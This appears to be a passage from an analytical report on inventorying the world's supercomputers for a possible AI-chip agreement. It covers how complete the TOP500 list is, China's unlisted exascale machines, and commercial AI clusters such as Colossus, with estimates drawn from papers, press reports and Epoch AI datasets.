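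Partitions also give governments a way to cheat. If the threshold applied to each entry separately, a laboratory could describe 150 H100s as ten partitions of 15 and declare none of them. The declaration should therefore have one line for each site, with the partitions listed beneath it and the threshold applied to their sum.

### Retired machines

The rising cut-off eventually removes small machines that their owners have scrapped, but it takes far too long to remove large ones. Sequoia's 2012 result of 16.32 petaflops would still have put it in the top 200 in June 2026, long after Livermore had retired it.

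The opposite mistake is to strike off a computer that is still running. Blue Waters ended its service for the NSF in December 2019. NCSA reports that the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images for the US government, then paid to keep it running, mainly to make elevation maps of the Arctic and Antarctic. It ran until the end of 2021, according to WordDisk's *Blue Waters*. A registrar who relied on the NSF's records would have missed two years of operation and the computer's change from general science to work for an intelligence agency.

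Even after a real shutdown, the chips may still be in use, because a laboratory can sell working accelerators. The registrar should keep the machine's entry open until the owner either shows that it has destroyed the chips or names the buyer. The buyer's own declaration should then list the same chips as received.

### Checking the list against public rosters

Comparing the TOP500 with somebody else's roster gives an idea of how much is missing. EuroHPC, the joint programme through which the European Union and participating countries buy supercomputers, is a convenient test. All of its operational supercomputers were on the June 2026 list, Institute of Physics Belgrade reports, including two newcomers in the top 50, DAEDALUS in Greece and Arrhenius in Sweden. The four largest are easy to find in the data file, where their site names begin with "EuroHPC":

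| Machine | Country | Rank in June 2026 | Accelerators implied by the core count |
|---|---|---|---|
| JUPITER Booster | Germany | 5 | 23,536 GH200 |
| LUMI | Finland | 11 | 11,664 MI250X |
| Leonardo | Italy | 12 | 13,824 A100 |
| MareNostrum 5 ACC | Spain | 16 | 4,480 H100 |

(Leonardo has a custom A100 with 124 multiprocessors. With the standard chip's 108, its cores don't divide evenly.)

The comparison finds no missing machines, but it is less thorough than it sounds. LUMI, Leonardo and MareNostrum 5 also have partitions without accelerators, so matching each machine to one row of the list doesn't account for all of it. EuroHPC owns few of the roughly 154 European systems on the list. Its roster leaves out Alps, Isambard-AI and Eni's machines, and it doesn't show how many other European machines never submitted a result.

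The list also leaves out machines that are still being built. The US Department of Energy's largest current machines, El Capitan, Frontier and Aurora, are all on it, but in November 2025 The Next Platform reported that the department was funding nine more at Oak Ridge, Argonne and Los Alamos over the next few years. One new machine, Lux, entered the list in 14th place a year later, according to Roach (2026), in *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers*. Any still under construction can't have an HPL result, so a registrar would have to take them from the department's announcements and mark them as planned.

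With a broader roster, a registrar could also estimate how many machines are on neither list. Biologists count fish in a similar way, by marking one catch and seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next. The formula is

total ≈ machines on list A × machines on list B ÷ machines on both

Suppose the TOP500 contains 300 scientific machines above some threshold, research funders' rosters contain 60, and 45 are on both. The estimated total is 300 × 60 ÷ 45 = 400. The two lists together name 315 machines, which leaves about 85 to find by other means.

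The formula assumes that a machine on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. EuroHPC's machines break this assumption, because the programme wants publicity for them and a high rank provides it. All of them are on the TOP500, so the formula would estimate that no machines are missing, but NCSA's boycott shows that at least one is. Classified machines also make the estimate too low, because they are on neither list. A registrar should therefore treat the result as a minimum, and choose rosters compiled without regard to rankings, such as electricity companies' lists of large customers.

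## Reconstructing China's missing machines

China accounts for the largest known gap in the TOP500. It had nearly half of all entries in November 2019 and has 18 now. At least two Chinese machines that would probably rank in the top five have never appeared on the list. A registrar has to reconstruct the missing machines from research papers, conference talks, a domestic Chinese ranking and remarks by a few well-informed outsiders.

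### When China stopped submitting

Sources disagree about when China left the TOP500. insideHPC says it stopped taking part in 2017, Tom's Hardware says it stopped submitting its fastest systems around 2021, and TechSpot (2026) dates its absence from 2023. Separating the flagship machines from the ordinary ones resolves most of the disagreement.

Sunway TaihuLight, in Wuxi, was the last Chinese machine to lead the list before LineShine, and 2017 was its last year at the top. Chinese participation kept growing for two more years, so submissions can't have stopped in 2017. There is also no good evidence that China had a faster machine to hold back before 2021.

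According to The Next Platform, two Chinese machines passed an exaflop on HPL in March 2021: Sunway OceanLight, also in Wuxi, and Tianhe-3, in Tianjin. Either would have taken first place from Fugaku on the June 2021 list, but neither appeared on that list or any later one. The right date for flagships is therefore 2021.

China kept submitting ordinary systems somewhat longer. TechSpot counted one new Chinese system in the June 2023 edition. ServeTheHome's *November 2023 Top500 New Systems Analysis* (2023) reports that by that November China was not submitting domestic systems, although the Chinese manufacturer Lenovo still submitted machines it had installed abroad. insideHPC's *At ISC 2024* (2024) cites TOP500 as saying that China reported no new machine in June 2024, and TOP500's *El Capitan achieves top spot, Frontier and Aurora follow behind* says the same of November 2024. This fits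 a Reuters report in The Express Tribune (2026), which calls LineShine the country's first listing in three years.

| Edition | Chinese systems | Average change per edition since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | 228 | – |
| November 2021 | 173 | −7% |
| November 2022 | 162 | −3% |
| June 2023 | 134 | −17% |
| November 2023 | 104 | −22% |
| June 2024 | 80 | −23% |
| November 2024 | 63 | −21% |
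| June 2026 | 30 | −22% |
| November 2026 | 18 | −40% |

The peak figure comes from the statistics that TOP500 publishes with the list, which put 45.6 percent of the systems, or 228, in China. The press release, TOP500 (2019), gives 227. It also counts one more system in the United States than the statistics do, so the compilers probably reassigned one machine between the two countries. The 2021 figure is from Eastmoney's *TOP500新增28套超算*, a Chinese analysis of the latest list, and the November 2023 figure is from DatacenterDynamics' *Frontier holds onto number one spot on Top500 list*.

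From June 2023 to June 2026, the count fell by an average of 21 to 23 percent per edition. This steady decline is consistent with sites no longer sending new results, because old entries stay on the list until faster machines displace them. A mass withdrawal would have caused a sudden drop.

The latest fall was steeper because a batch of old machines reached the cut-off together. Eastmoney found that 28 systems dropped off in November 2026, 14 of them in China. Most of the 28 had only general-purpose Intel processors from 2017 to 2019, and Lenovo had built 17 of them. (Fourteen departures and one arrival would leave China with 17 systems, so one of the published counts is off by one.)

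In *China's influence wanes in global supercomputing rankings amid US restrictions*, Hsiao links the decline after June 2023 to the US blacklisting of Inspur, a large Chinese server manufacturer, in March 2023. The blacklisting could explain a shortage of new machines, but not why Chinese sites submitted none, since Lenovo and others could still build them.

The loss of ordinary Chinese entries damages an inventory less than one would expect from their number, because older editions still describe these machines and many were the hosting clusters that inflated the list around 2018. The flagship systems are a bigger problem because no edition has ever described them.

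### What is known about OceanLight and Tianhe-3

The best evidence for OceanLight comes from scientists who used it. Teams competing for the Gordon Bell Prize, an annual award for achievements in scientific computing, have to show how well their programs run on very large machines, so their papers usually describe the hardware. *Closing the "Quantum Supremacy" Gap* (2021), which won the prize that year, reports a simulation of a quantum circuit on 107,520 SW26010P processors, each with 390 cores, for a total of 41,932,800 cores.

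Later papers give broadly similar figures. *Towards Exascale Computation for Turbomachinery Flows* (2023) gives the machine more than 100,000 processors. *PWDFT-SW* (2024) cites runs on 35.9 million and 40 million cores, which correspond to about 92,000 and 102,600 processors. *Deep Learning-Enabled Supercritical Flame Simulation at Detailed Chemistry and Real-Fluid Accuracy* (2025) puts the whole machine at 102,400 nodes with one processor each.

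That last figure is 5,120 lower than the number of processors used in the 2021 run, so OceanLight must have had at least 107,520 processors in 2021. The network connects nodes in groups of 256, and the higher figure corresponds to exactly 420 groups and the lower to exactly 400. Perhaps 20 groups later left service or moved to other work, and a registrar would want to know what happened to them.

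*PWDFT-SW* also describes a program that ran on 399,360 "nodes", which is almost certainly a slip for cores. The figure is nearly four times the number of nodes in OceanLight, and it exactly matches the number of cores in 1,024 of the machine's 390-core processors, so the program probably used 1,024 processors.

The 2025 flame paper also gives each processor's peak speed, 13.824 teraflops in FP64 and 55.296 in FP16. For the two machine sizes, the FP64 peak is

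102,400 × 13.824 teraflops ≈ 1.42 exaflops

107,520 × 13.824 teraflops ≈ 1.49 exaflops

OceanLight's HPL speed is less certain. TechRadar's *China may be secretly sitting on the two most powerful supercomputers*, citing The Next Platform, gives 1.3 exaflops. David Kahaner, director of the Asian Technology Information Program, estimates 1.05 exaflops sustained and 1.3 at peak, according to DatacenterDynamics. TaihuLight reached 74 percent of its peak on HPL. At the same percentage, OceanLight would reach 1.05 to 1.10 exaflops, which supports Kahaner's sustained figure, though his peak figure looks too low.

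OceanLight, the most famous missing supercomputer, has a peak FP16 speed of 5.7 to 5.9 exaflops, or about 5,700 to 6,000 H100-equivalents, which is less than half of Eagle's AI throughput. It therefore matters less for a chip agreement than its FP64 speed implies, though its capacity is still several hundred times the draft treaty's threshold.

The evidence for Tianhe-3 is weaker because it is mostly press reports and expert estimates. TechRadar reports an HPL score almost identical to OceanLight's but says the date of the test is unclear. DatacenterDynamics gives Kahaner's estimate as 1.7 exaflops peak and 1.3 sustained. These figures may not be independent, since outsiders who follow Chinese supercomputing tend to talk to the same people.

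Dongarra has vouched for the machines several times. In 2022, for example, he told Chik, "We know they exist", and pointed to the research papers (*No sign of China's new supercomputers among world's Top500*). After a workshop in Beijing in 2023, he said that three exascale machines might already be running (Ling, *US guru says China's supercomputer power may exceed all countries*). He also said they had not run the benchmarks, which conflicts with The Next Platform's account of March 2021. He may have meant official runs, and the conflict doesn't affect the chip count.

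His statement to the Wall Street Journal in 2024 that China had machines faster than America's is plausible but unproven. Asia Times gives the peak speed of Frontier, then first on the list, as 1.68 exaflops, almost the same as Kahaner's estimate for Tianhe-3. Frontier's HPL speed at the time was 1.206 exaflops, slightly below Kahaner's estimate of 1.3 for Tianhe-3 and between the two estimates for OceanLight, 1.05 and 1.3.

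The third machine's identity is unclear. Chinese state media reported in 2018 that the country had completed three exascale prototypes, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *China has more supercomputer power than any other country*. Two were forerunners of OceanLight and Tianhe-3. The server maker Sugon built the other for the national centre in Shenzhen, which now has LineShine. Sugon's full-size machine may be somewhere else, or Shenzhen may have dropped it in favour of LineShine.

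### Why the machines stayed off the list

Fear of American sanctions is the usual explanation for the two machines' absence from the list. Dongarra speculated to Ling that a Chinese machine in first place might lead Washington to restrict technology further. The timing gives this explanation some support, since the United States blacklisted the laboratories and suppliers behind both machines in April 2021, a month after the HPL runs.

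This explanation has two problems. The developers were already on the blacklist when the June 2021 edition came out, so they had less to lose. And if China wanted to hide the machines, it would hardly have let its scientists publish the number of processors in competition for an international prize. A milder version is more plausible, because a paper on quantum circuits attracts far less political attention than first place on the TOP500 and can leave out who manufactured the chips.

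Two accounts suggest that the centres were told not to submit. In 2022 a Chinese scientist involved in supercomputing told the South China Morning Post that submissions had "halted indefinitely", and blamed trade frictions with the United States (*China's supercomputer Sunway TaihuLight falls to sixth place*). The newspaper withheld his name because he was not authorised to speak to the press. Tom's Hardware reported Dongarra as saying that Chinese colleagues had told him they were not permitted to submit (*Supercomputing icon warns that China could have the world's fastest supercomputers*).

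Both accounts are second-hand, and neither mentions a written order. But they seem to come from different people, and an instruction would explain why centres in two cities, with different chips and developers, kept equally quiet. The Next Platform also reports that a contact at a Chinese facility was already complaining in April 2021 that the engineers would get no international recognition. An instruction is therefore the best-supported explanation, and fear of sanctions is a plausible but unproven reason for it.

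Some people also told The Next Platform they suspected that China did not want to take first place only to lose it within months to Frontier, which most people then expected in November 2021. Frontier was late, so China would have led two editions, but officials could not have known that in the spring. No direct evidence supports this theory, and it doesn't explain five more years of silence.

### China's own TOP100

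The Chinese Society of Computer Science ranks the country's 100 fastest machines, a possible substitute for the TOP500, but its 2024 list has no exascale machine. The 100 systems together reach 1.406 exaflops, up from 1.398 in 2023, according to Tom's Hardware's *China releases Top 100 supercomputer list for 2024*. That total is about the estimated speed of Tianhe-3 alone.

Tom's Hardware and DatacenterDynamics found no new systems in the 2024 edition, but insideHPC found two small ones with a combined peak of 11.1 petaflops. Systems typically reach 70 to 80 percent of their peak on HPL, so these two would add about 8 or 9 petaflops, minus the contribution of the two systems they displaced. The total rose by 8 petaflops, so insideHPC is probably right.

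Most of the leading owners and processors are anonymous:

| Rank | Owner | Processors | Cores | HPL speed (petaflops) | Peak (petaflops) | Year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unnamed supercomputing centre | Many-core, unnamed | 15,974,400 | 487.94 | 620 | 2023 |
| 2 | Unnamed network company | General-purpose and graphics, unnamed | 460,000 | 208.26 | 390 | 2022 |
| 3 | Unnamed network company | General-purpose and graphics, unnamed | 285,000 | 125.04 | 240 | 2021 |
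| 4 | National centre in Wuxi (TaihuLight) | Sunway SW26010 | 10,649,600 | 93.02 | 125 | 2016 |
| 5 | Unnamed network company | General-purpose and graphics, unnamed | 190,000 | 87.04 | 160 | 2021 |

The core count of the first machine reveals more than its compilers may have intended:

15,974,400 ÷ 390 = 40,960

It divides exactly by the number of cores in OceanLight's processor, and the result is the number of processors in TaihuLight. The machine is therefore very probably a Sunway system with TaihuLight's layout and OceanLight's generation of chips. (insideHPC, which relied on machine translation, gives 160,000 processors, but the cores don't divide evenly by that number.)

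The anonymous machine's result also improves the estimate for OceanLight. It reaches 11.9 teraflops per processor on HPL, and at that rate OceanLight's 107,520 processors would reach 1.28 exaflops, close to the 1.3 that TechRadar reported. The 1.28 figure is probably a little high, because the anonymous machine's listed peak implies that its chips run about 10 percent faster than OceanLight's. A range of 1.05 to 1.3 exaflops covers both calculations.

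A registrar can't add the two machines together, because the anonymous one may be either a separate installation or a part of OceanLight that its operator was allowed to report. The 2023 date and the higher peak per chip make a separate machine slightly more likely.

The three machines that belong to network companies have nearly the same peak speed per core, so they probably share a design. Tom's Hardware mentions speculation that the top systems use standard foreign chips that their owners obtained through unofficial channels. If the accelerators are NVIDIA A100s, their FP16 peak is 16 times their FP64 peak, and the three machines together have

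(390 + 240 + 160) petaflops × 16 ≈ 12.6 exaflops

This equals about 12,800 H100s, or twice OceanLight's AI throughput. The figure could be quite different with Chinese accelerators. The TOP100's compilers have left out the processor names, which are the information a chip agreement would need most.

### LineShine's debut

Evidence of LineShine appeared in the research literature ten months before the TOP500 listed the machine in June 2026. The flame paper of August 2025 describes tests on an "LS pilot system" of 256 nodes, each with two LX2 processors. A registrar could have learned about LineShine then by searching new papers for unfamiliar processor names. The Shenzhen centre announced the full machine in April 2026, with a target of 2 exaflops, according to PC Gamer's *China's upcoming all-CPU supercomputer plans to add an extra 47,000 processors*.

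Its developers have since been unusually open. Dongarra inspected the machine in Shenzhen, according to World Trade Scanner's *China's LineShine Supercomputer Overtakes U.S. Rival*, and published a technical description on the day of the June list, *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (Dongarra, 2026). The chief designer, Lu Yutong of Sun Yat-sen University, presented its layout at a TOP500 session in Hamburg. Lockwood, who keeps public notes on the machine, reports that her diagram shows 184 frames. Each frame holds 16 blades of eight nodes:

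184 × 16 × 8 = 23,552 nodes

The core count in the TOP500 entry implies 22,680 nodes, 872 fewer than the diagram shows, so some nodes may have missed the HPL run. PC Gamer reported that a second phase would add 47,000 processors. With two processors per node, the diagram's 23,552 nodes would have 47,104, so the second phase is probably the machine now on the list. Tom's Hardware says an earlier phase ran on Huawei servers. If the second phase is instead a further extension, the site will roughly double in size.

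China may have submitted LineShine after withholding OceanLight partly because LineShine uses domestic parts. Tom's Hardware argues that the United States can't retaliate by cutting off Western components that LineShine doesn't use. But OceanLight's processor was also a Chinese design, so this can't be the whole explanation. The two machines may differ in where their chips were made. In 2021 The Next Platform wrote that China still lacked advanced chip factories of its own and depended on foreign ones. Tom's Hardware considers China's SMIC the obvious candidate for manufacturing the LX2, though nobody has confirmed it. If SMIC did make the chip, LineShine is less exposed to sanctions than its predecessors were.

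Tom's Hardware also cites reports that LineShine's developers used no public funding, which would reduce the government's political exposure. The claim is hard to assess, but the state is clearly involved whoever paid for the hardware, because the machine is in a national centre and a professor at a public university led its design.

Prestige is the motive with the most visible evidence. Lu went to Hamburg to collect the award, and Sun Yat-sen University celebrated the result in *SYSU-Led Supercomputer LineShine Tops 2026 TOP500 Global Ranking* (2026). Ma (2026) emphasised the home-grown technology in *China's LineShine retains top world supercomputer ranking, leads two global benchmarks*, published in the state-owned Global Times. Addison Snell, who heads the analyst firm Intersect360 Research, told Reuters he was surprised that China submitted the system and wanted the recognition, but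 not by its speed. Prestige was also available in 2021, however, so something else must have changed. The likeliest candidate is greater confidence in domestic supply.

### CTyun HPC and two readings of the return

China's only new entry in November 2026 was CTyun HPC – shanghai15, from China Telecom's cloud business. Its Hygon processors and MetaX accelerators are both Chinese. According to ServerNews, Hygon's chips had last appeared in a new entry in November 2018. The system's name suggests that the company numbers its Shanghai installations, so a registrar should ask whether there are 14 others.

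One reading is that China is resuming participation. After three years with no new entries, it has had one in each of two successive editions, one from a national research centre and one from a telecommunications company. If there was an instruction not to submit, someone has lifted it or begun granting exceptions. LineShine's developers also provided more than the minimum, including a power figure and results on two companion benchmarks. China has returned to a voluntary register before, when it resumed reporting to the UN arms register in 2007.

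The other reading is that China discloses only what suits it. Both new entries are publicity for Chinese chips, while OceanLight and Tianhe-3 are still missing from the list more than five years after their reported HPL runs. TOP500 (2026) remarked with the November list that "No other big system from China was reported". The Associated Press' *For the first time since 2017, it's China, not the U.S* (2026) noted in June that the five listed exascale machines were the only publicly verified ones in the world, and the November list added none.

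Later lists should help to show whether China is resuming participation or disclosing selectively. At the usual loss of about 22 percent per edition, China's 18 systems would shrink to 14 by June 2027 and 11 by November 2027 if it submitted nothing. It would need about four new entries per edition to stay level. If participation is resuming, the total should stop falling, and the newcomers should include ordinary machines, such as mid-ranked university clusters with foreign chips. OceanLight might also get a belated entry, since its speed is already largely known. If disclosure is selective, one or two Chinese newcomers would appear each year, nearly all of them record-breakers or systems built to demonstrate a new domestic chip.

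Selective disclosure fits the evidence better so far, although there are only two entries to judge by. An unremarkable Chinese machine on the June 2027 list would be stronger evidence of a real return to the list than another Chinese machine in first place.

### A table of known and suspected machines

Until China declares its machines, a registrar can keep a provisional table of them. For each machine, the registrar should find the largest number of processors that any paper reports using in a single run, which gives a minimum size. Multiplying that number by the peak speed of each processor gives a theoretical peak, and a similar machine's HPL result suggests what share of that peak the machine would likely reach on HPL. The registrar can then check the result against press reports and experts' estimates.

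The table rates confidence that a machine exists separately from confidence in its speed. A rating is high when it is based on a published result or several users' papers, and low when it is based on a single remark or a vague announcement.

| Machine | Evidence | HPL speed (exaflops) | Confidence that it exists | Confidence in the speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine, Shenzhen | TOP500 entry, users' papers, Dongarra's visit | 2.198, measured | High | High |
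| Sunway OceanLight, Wuxi | Users' papers with processor counts, press reports | 1.05–1.3 | High | Medium |
| Tianhe-3, Tianjin | Press reports, Kahaner's estimate, Dongarra's statements | About 1.3 | Medium to high | Low |
| First on China's TOP100 | Anonymous entry, core count that matches Sunway chips | 0.49 | High, but possibly part of OceanLight | Medium |
| Second, third and fifth on the TOP100 | Anonymous entries | 0.42 together | Medium | Medium |
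| Tianhe Xingyi, Guangzhou | The centre's own announcement | Above 0.06, upper limit unknown | High | Low |
| Machine with Hygon processors | A remark by Dongarra | About 2 | Low | Low |

Tianhe Xingyi's range is wide because the Guangzhou centre said in December 2023 only that it was much faster than Tianhe-2, whose upgraded version reached 0.061 exaflops. Tom's Hardware suggested that Tianhe Xingyi might be faster than Frontier. Tom's Hardware also reported the Hygon machine in 2024, but said nobody had confirmed it. It could be the machine Sugon was developing for Shenzhen, so a registrar shouldn't list the two separately without further evidence.

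Excluding LineShine and Tianhe Xingyi, the missing machines total about 2.8 exaflops if the first TOP100 system is part of OceanLight and the Hygon machine does not exist. If both are real, separate machines and OceanLight's speed is at the top of its range, the total is 5.5 exaflops. They would add 14 to 28 percent to the November list's combined speed of 19.57 exaflops. The Hygon machine accounts for about three quarters of that uncertainty, so the registrar should ask Beijing about it first.

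## Accounting for commercial AI clusters

The clusters that companies build to train and run AI models are a much larger omission from the TOP500 than China's missing machines. One of them, xAI's Colossus 2, probably has several times the AI throughput of all 500 listed systems combined.

### Company machines on and off the list

Some companies do submit results. The chip counts in this table come from the core counts that TOP500 published in June 2026.

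| Machine | Owner | Rank in June 2026 | HPL speed (petaflops) | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPC7 | Eni | 6 | 571.5 | 13,736 MI300A | 13,600 |
| Eagle | Microsoft | 7 | 561.2 | 14,400 H100 | 14,400 |
| HPC6 | Eni | 8 | 477.9 | 13,320 MI250X | 5,200 |
| CHIE-4 | SoftBank | 21 | 135.4 | 4,088 B200 | 9,300 |

(AMD rates the MI250X at 383 teraflops in FP16, well under half an H100.)

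Balci also names NVIDIA, Nebius, Core42, Yotta, NTT, Telus and the translation company DeepL among the owners of listed AI systems. Microsoft is the only one of the largest American cloud companies in that group.

The four machines in the table are together equivalent to about 42,000 H100s. Pilz and colleagues report that Colossus, xAI's first large cluster, had 200,000 chips in March 2025, and they think 150,000 were H100s and 50,000 were the similar H200. They estimate that the hardware cost $7 billion and that the site needed about 300 megawatts. Colossus would reach 7.8 exaflops on HPL if it matched Eagle's 39 teraflops per chip. That is three and a half times LineShine's speed and 40 percent of the combined speed of the November 2026 list.

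Colossus 2 is larger still, with over 550,000 Blackwell chips by Cozma's figure. That is equivalent to about 1.25 million H100s if the chips have the B200's FP16 speed. The cluster's HPL speed depends heavily on which Blackwell model it uses. With B200s running at CHIE-4's speed per chip, it would reach about 18 exaflops, nearly the combined speed of all the systems on the list. With B300s, its theoretical FP64 peak would be only 0.7 exaflops, too low for the top five.

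### The list's share of the world's AI computing

A rough way to express the list's size in H100s is to divide its combined HPL speed by Eagle's speed per chip:

19.57 exaflops ÷ 39 teraflops ≈ 500,000 H100s

翁 reports Epoch AI's estimate that the world has more than 15 million H100-equivalents. The TOP500 list would then account for about 3.3 percent of the world total, but the list's figure is based on FP64 speed and Epoch AI's on AI computing.

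Converting the ten leading machines individually shows roughly how large the error is. By the first method, they equal about 253,000 H100s. Their FP16 peaks total about 191 exaflops, or 193,000 H100-equivalents, which is roughly a quarter less. Compared with the first method, LineShine lowers the total most, while Aurora raises it because Intel rates each of its 63,744 accelerators at about 830 teraflops in FP16.

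The other 490 systems include H100 clusters, newer AI machines and many computers with no accelerators. If they had no AI throughput, the list's total would stay at 193,000 H100-equivalents. If they all had Eagle's ratio of FP16 to HPL speed, the total would be about 440,000. The list therefore probably contains 1.3 to 3 percent of the world's AI computing. Epoch AI's world total is also an estimate, but even if it were 30 percent too high, the list's share would be under 4 percent.

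This share is probably falling quickly. The list's combined speed rose 31 percent, from 14.99 exaflops in November 2025 to 19.57 a year later, and LineShine supplied almost half of the increase. According to 翁, Epoch AI estimates that the AI computing power added worldwide each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year. If the installed total grows at that rate too, the list's share will roughly halve every year.

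### Why the owners don't submit

A cluster cannot do paying work while it runs HPL. Colossus would need about two hours for a run at Eagle's speed per chip, with a matrix that filled 80 percent of its memory. Spread over four years, the $7 billion cost of the hardware comes to about $200,000 an hour, so the run would cost $400,000, and a full day of tuning beforehand would cost nearly $5 million.

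But $5 million is less than 0.1 percent of what the hardware cost, so the expense alone doesn't explain why companies stay off the list. Delaying a training run may matter more to them. *The supercomputer race no longer means what it used to* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes HPL as a distraction for the owners of private clusters.

The companies also have little to gain from an HPL score. Lockwood, in *HPC In An AI World*, writes that supercomputing centres used to use these scores to convince politicians and other funders that they were doing good work. Politicians now understand "hundreds of thousands of GPUs" or gigawatts, and nobody needs a benchmark to prove those. The same is probably true of AI companies' investors and customers. This somewhat helps a registrar, since a chip count is closer to what an agreement needs than an HPL score is. But nobody checks the numbers companies announce,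 and some of them refer to chips that haven't arrived.

Secrecy is the third reason, though the evidence for it is thin. In the forum thread *AMD now has more compute on the top 500 than Nvidia* (rbanffy, 2024), an anonymous commenter who claimed to have worked on AI infrastructure wrote that six companies had clusters faster than anything on the list. According to the commenter, these companies saw no reason to submit, and some wanted to keep the size of their clusters secret. Secrecy can't be every company's motive, because some publicise their chip counts. It is a more plausible motive for Google, which hardly publicises where it uses its TPUs, according to Pilz and colleagues.

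Lockwood (2025) writes in *SC'25 recap* that AI and cloud companies never really started submitting to the list. He worked at Microsoft before joining the storage company VAST Data, so he probably knows the industry's habits well. China, by contrast, took part and later withdrew. A registrar would therefore find much less in older editions about these companies' clusters than about Chinese university machines.

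### The record low of 27 new systems

The November 2026 list had 27 new systems, a record low "by a wide margin", according to TOP500. 翁 reports that the compilers told Network World growth had moved to "AI factories", and from capability systems, which are built for the largest single problems, to capacity systems, which handle many jobs for many users.

A year earlier, when he presented the November 2025 list, Strohmaier was less sure of the cause. He said growth had slowed tremendously but that the compilers had no proof of why. The Next Platform calculated that the 45 new machines on that list had a combined peak of 1.48 exaflops, about half the capacity added in June 2025 and roughly a third of that added in November 2024. It attributed the high 2024 figure to American national laboratories replacing their largest machines. Part of the decline may therefore be a lull between purchases.

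Supply is another possible cause. Lockwood noticed that the only Blackwell systems on the November 2025 list used eight-chip servers, although cloud companies were filling new data centres with 72-chip racks. Strohmaier suggested that scientific centres were uneasy about Blackwell. Lockwood thought the centres had to wait until NVIDIA had filled the cloud companies' orders. He expected large Blackwell systems to appear on the list in 2026 or 2027, if at all.

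A registrar needs to know whether scientific centres bought few machines because they couldn't get chips, or bought machines and stopped reporting them. In the first case, a list with few new entries is an accurate record of scientific computing, but in the second, the list is becoming less complete. The compilers' remark about AI factories is consistent with both explanations, so comparing the list with research funders' purchase records would be more informative.

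The list could also change in ways that attract more companies. Lockwood reports that Dongarra, Strohmaier and their colleague Horst Simon are handing control to SIGHPC, the supercomputing group of the Association for Computing Machinery, but will stay on the steering committee. New rules that allowed emulated FP64 would remove one obstacle for owners of recent AI chips. The machine time the benchmark takes, companies' secrecy and the lack of anyone who wants the result would remain obstacles.

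### Epoch AI's datasets

Pilz and colleagues, most of whom work at Epoch AI, collected public information on 501 leading AI supercomputers from 2019 to early 2025. They searched the web, checked existing compilations and took many details from company announcements. They also used TOP500 entries with large numbers of accelerators and Epoch AI's database of notable AI models. For each system they looked for the owner, location, start date, and number and type of chips.

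The dataset covers an estimated 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, based on a comparison with chip production and sales. Coverage is better for the clusters that matter most to AI development. The dataset includes about half of the systems used for the 25 largest known training runs.

Industry's share of the computing power in the dataset rose from 40 percent in 2019 to 80 percent in 2025. The authors consider the overall distribution broadly representative, but the true industry share is probably higher. Scientific machines with many accelerators are easy to find because they often have a TOP500 entry, while a company can build a cluster without announcing it. Five American cloud companies hold 71 percent of the world's AI computing power, which also suggests that the dataset understates industry's share.

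The gap has probably also grown since the study. The leading industry systems grew 2.7-fold a year and the leading public ones 1.9-fold. If total capacity in each sector followed the same trend, industry's lead would grow from 4 to 1 in early 2025 to about 8 to 1 by early 2027, giving industry about 89 percent of the total.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, describe two other Epoch AI datasets, one on who owns the world's AI chips and one on where the largest data centres are:

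| Dataset | What it records | Estimated coverage |
|---|---|---|
| AI supercomputers | Individual systems, with owner and chips | 10–20% of capacity |
| Chip ownership | Number of chips each company owns | 15.7 of 20.2 million chips (78%) |
| Data centre catalogue | Individual large sites | About 15% of chips |

(The 20.2 million counts chips, many of them weaker than an H100, so it doesn't contradict the estimate of 15 million H100-equivalents.)

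Together the last two datasets cover most owners but few buildings. About 3 million chips are at sites in the catalogue. If all of those are among the chips with known owners, Epoch AI can name the owners of another 12.7 million chips but not the sites. A registrar could ask these companies for addresses and check the answers against a rough total number of chips. Systems on the TOP500 can usually be traced to a site, but there is no total against which to check the list.

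The 4.5 million chips without a named owner are more troublesome. About 1.12 million are in China's share, and the other 3.36 million belong to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. That second group presumably includes universities and public laboratories, so the TOP500 could help account for some of it, but not much. The entire list has the AI throughput of at most about 440,000 H100s, and some of that already belongs to named companies.

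Epoch AI found the sites in its catalogue through public sources and checked them against permits, company documents and satellite images. It looked only for large facilities, so a more thorough search would find more sites. Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit for reliable detection by satellite at about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. Below that, a data centre's cooling equipment is harder to tell from an ordinary building's.

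The limit, measured in H100-equivalents, will rise as chips become more efficient. Pilz and colleagues found that AI supercomputers' performance per watt improved 1.34-fold a year. At that rate, a 10-megawatt site that holds 10,000 H100-equivalents today could hold about 18,000 in two years without becoming easier to see.

### Whether scientific machines can have their own declaration

One could argue that none of this matters for an inventory of scientific machines. A cap on AI chips would mainly target companies, so the parties would have to collect data on commercial clusters anyway, from chip sales and the companies themselves, and would put it in a separate declaration. The TOP500 would then only have to cover scientific machines, and a registrar could delete Eagle and CHIE-4 and leave them to whoever compiles the commercial declaration.

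This argument is right that the TOP500 is a poor starting point for finding commercial clusters, since Epoch AI has named the owners of three quarters of the chips. But it also assumes that each machine clearly belongs in one declaration or the other, which is becoming less true.

Scientists don't always need a machine of their own. The project that won the 2025 Gordon Bell Prize, a tsunami warning system for the Pacific coast of North America, depended on a large calculation that its developers split into 621 independent parts. Each part needed 512 NVIDIA A100s for about an hour. Italy's Leonardo could in principle run 27 parts at a time and finish in 23 hours, while a team renting a single block of 512 chips would need 26 days. Lockwood notes that the work could be spread across several research centres and cloud providers. Part of the project would then run on machines from the commercial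 declaration.

Users can also rent computing from other countries. Pilz and colleagues point out that a system's location doesn't determine who uses it, because many owners sell remote access. A country could therefore have an active research community but very few scientific machines to declare.

Public machines are becoming more commercial. The US Department of Energy's Lux, at Oak Ridge, is the first of two systems in a $1 billion deal with AMD, according to Roach. The laboratory said in its announcement that Lux would use Oracle's cloud infrastructure, though Lockwood couldn't tell what this meant. Argonne National Laboratory has announced a similar arrangement with Oracle and NVIDIA for two machines, Equinox and the 100,000-chip Solstice. The Department of Energy speaks of sharing investment and computing power with industry. In Europe, EuroHPC wants to partner with companies to build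 "AI Gigafactories" of 100,000 processors.

The terms of these partnerships are mostly unpublished. Lockwood speculates that cloud companies will build commercial data centres on federal land beside the laboratories and give the department a share of the computing in return. The department has offered sites for up to 1 gigawatt at Argonne and 800 megawatts at Oak Ridge. If he is right, one data centre could serve a national laboratory and an AI company at the same time.

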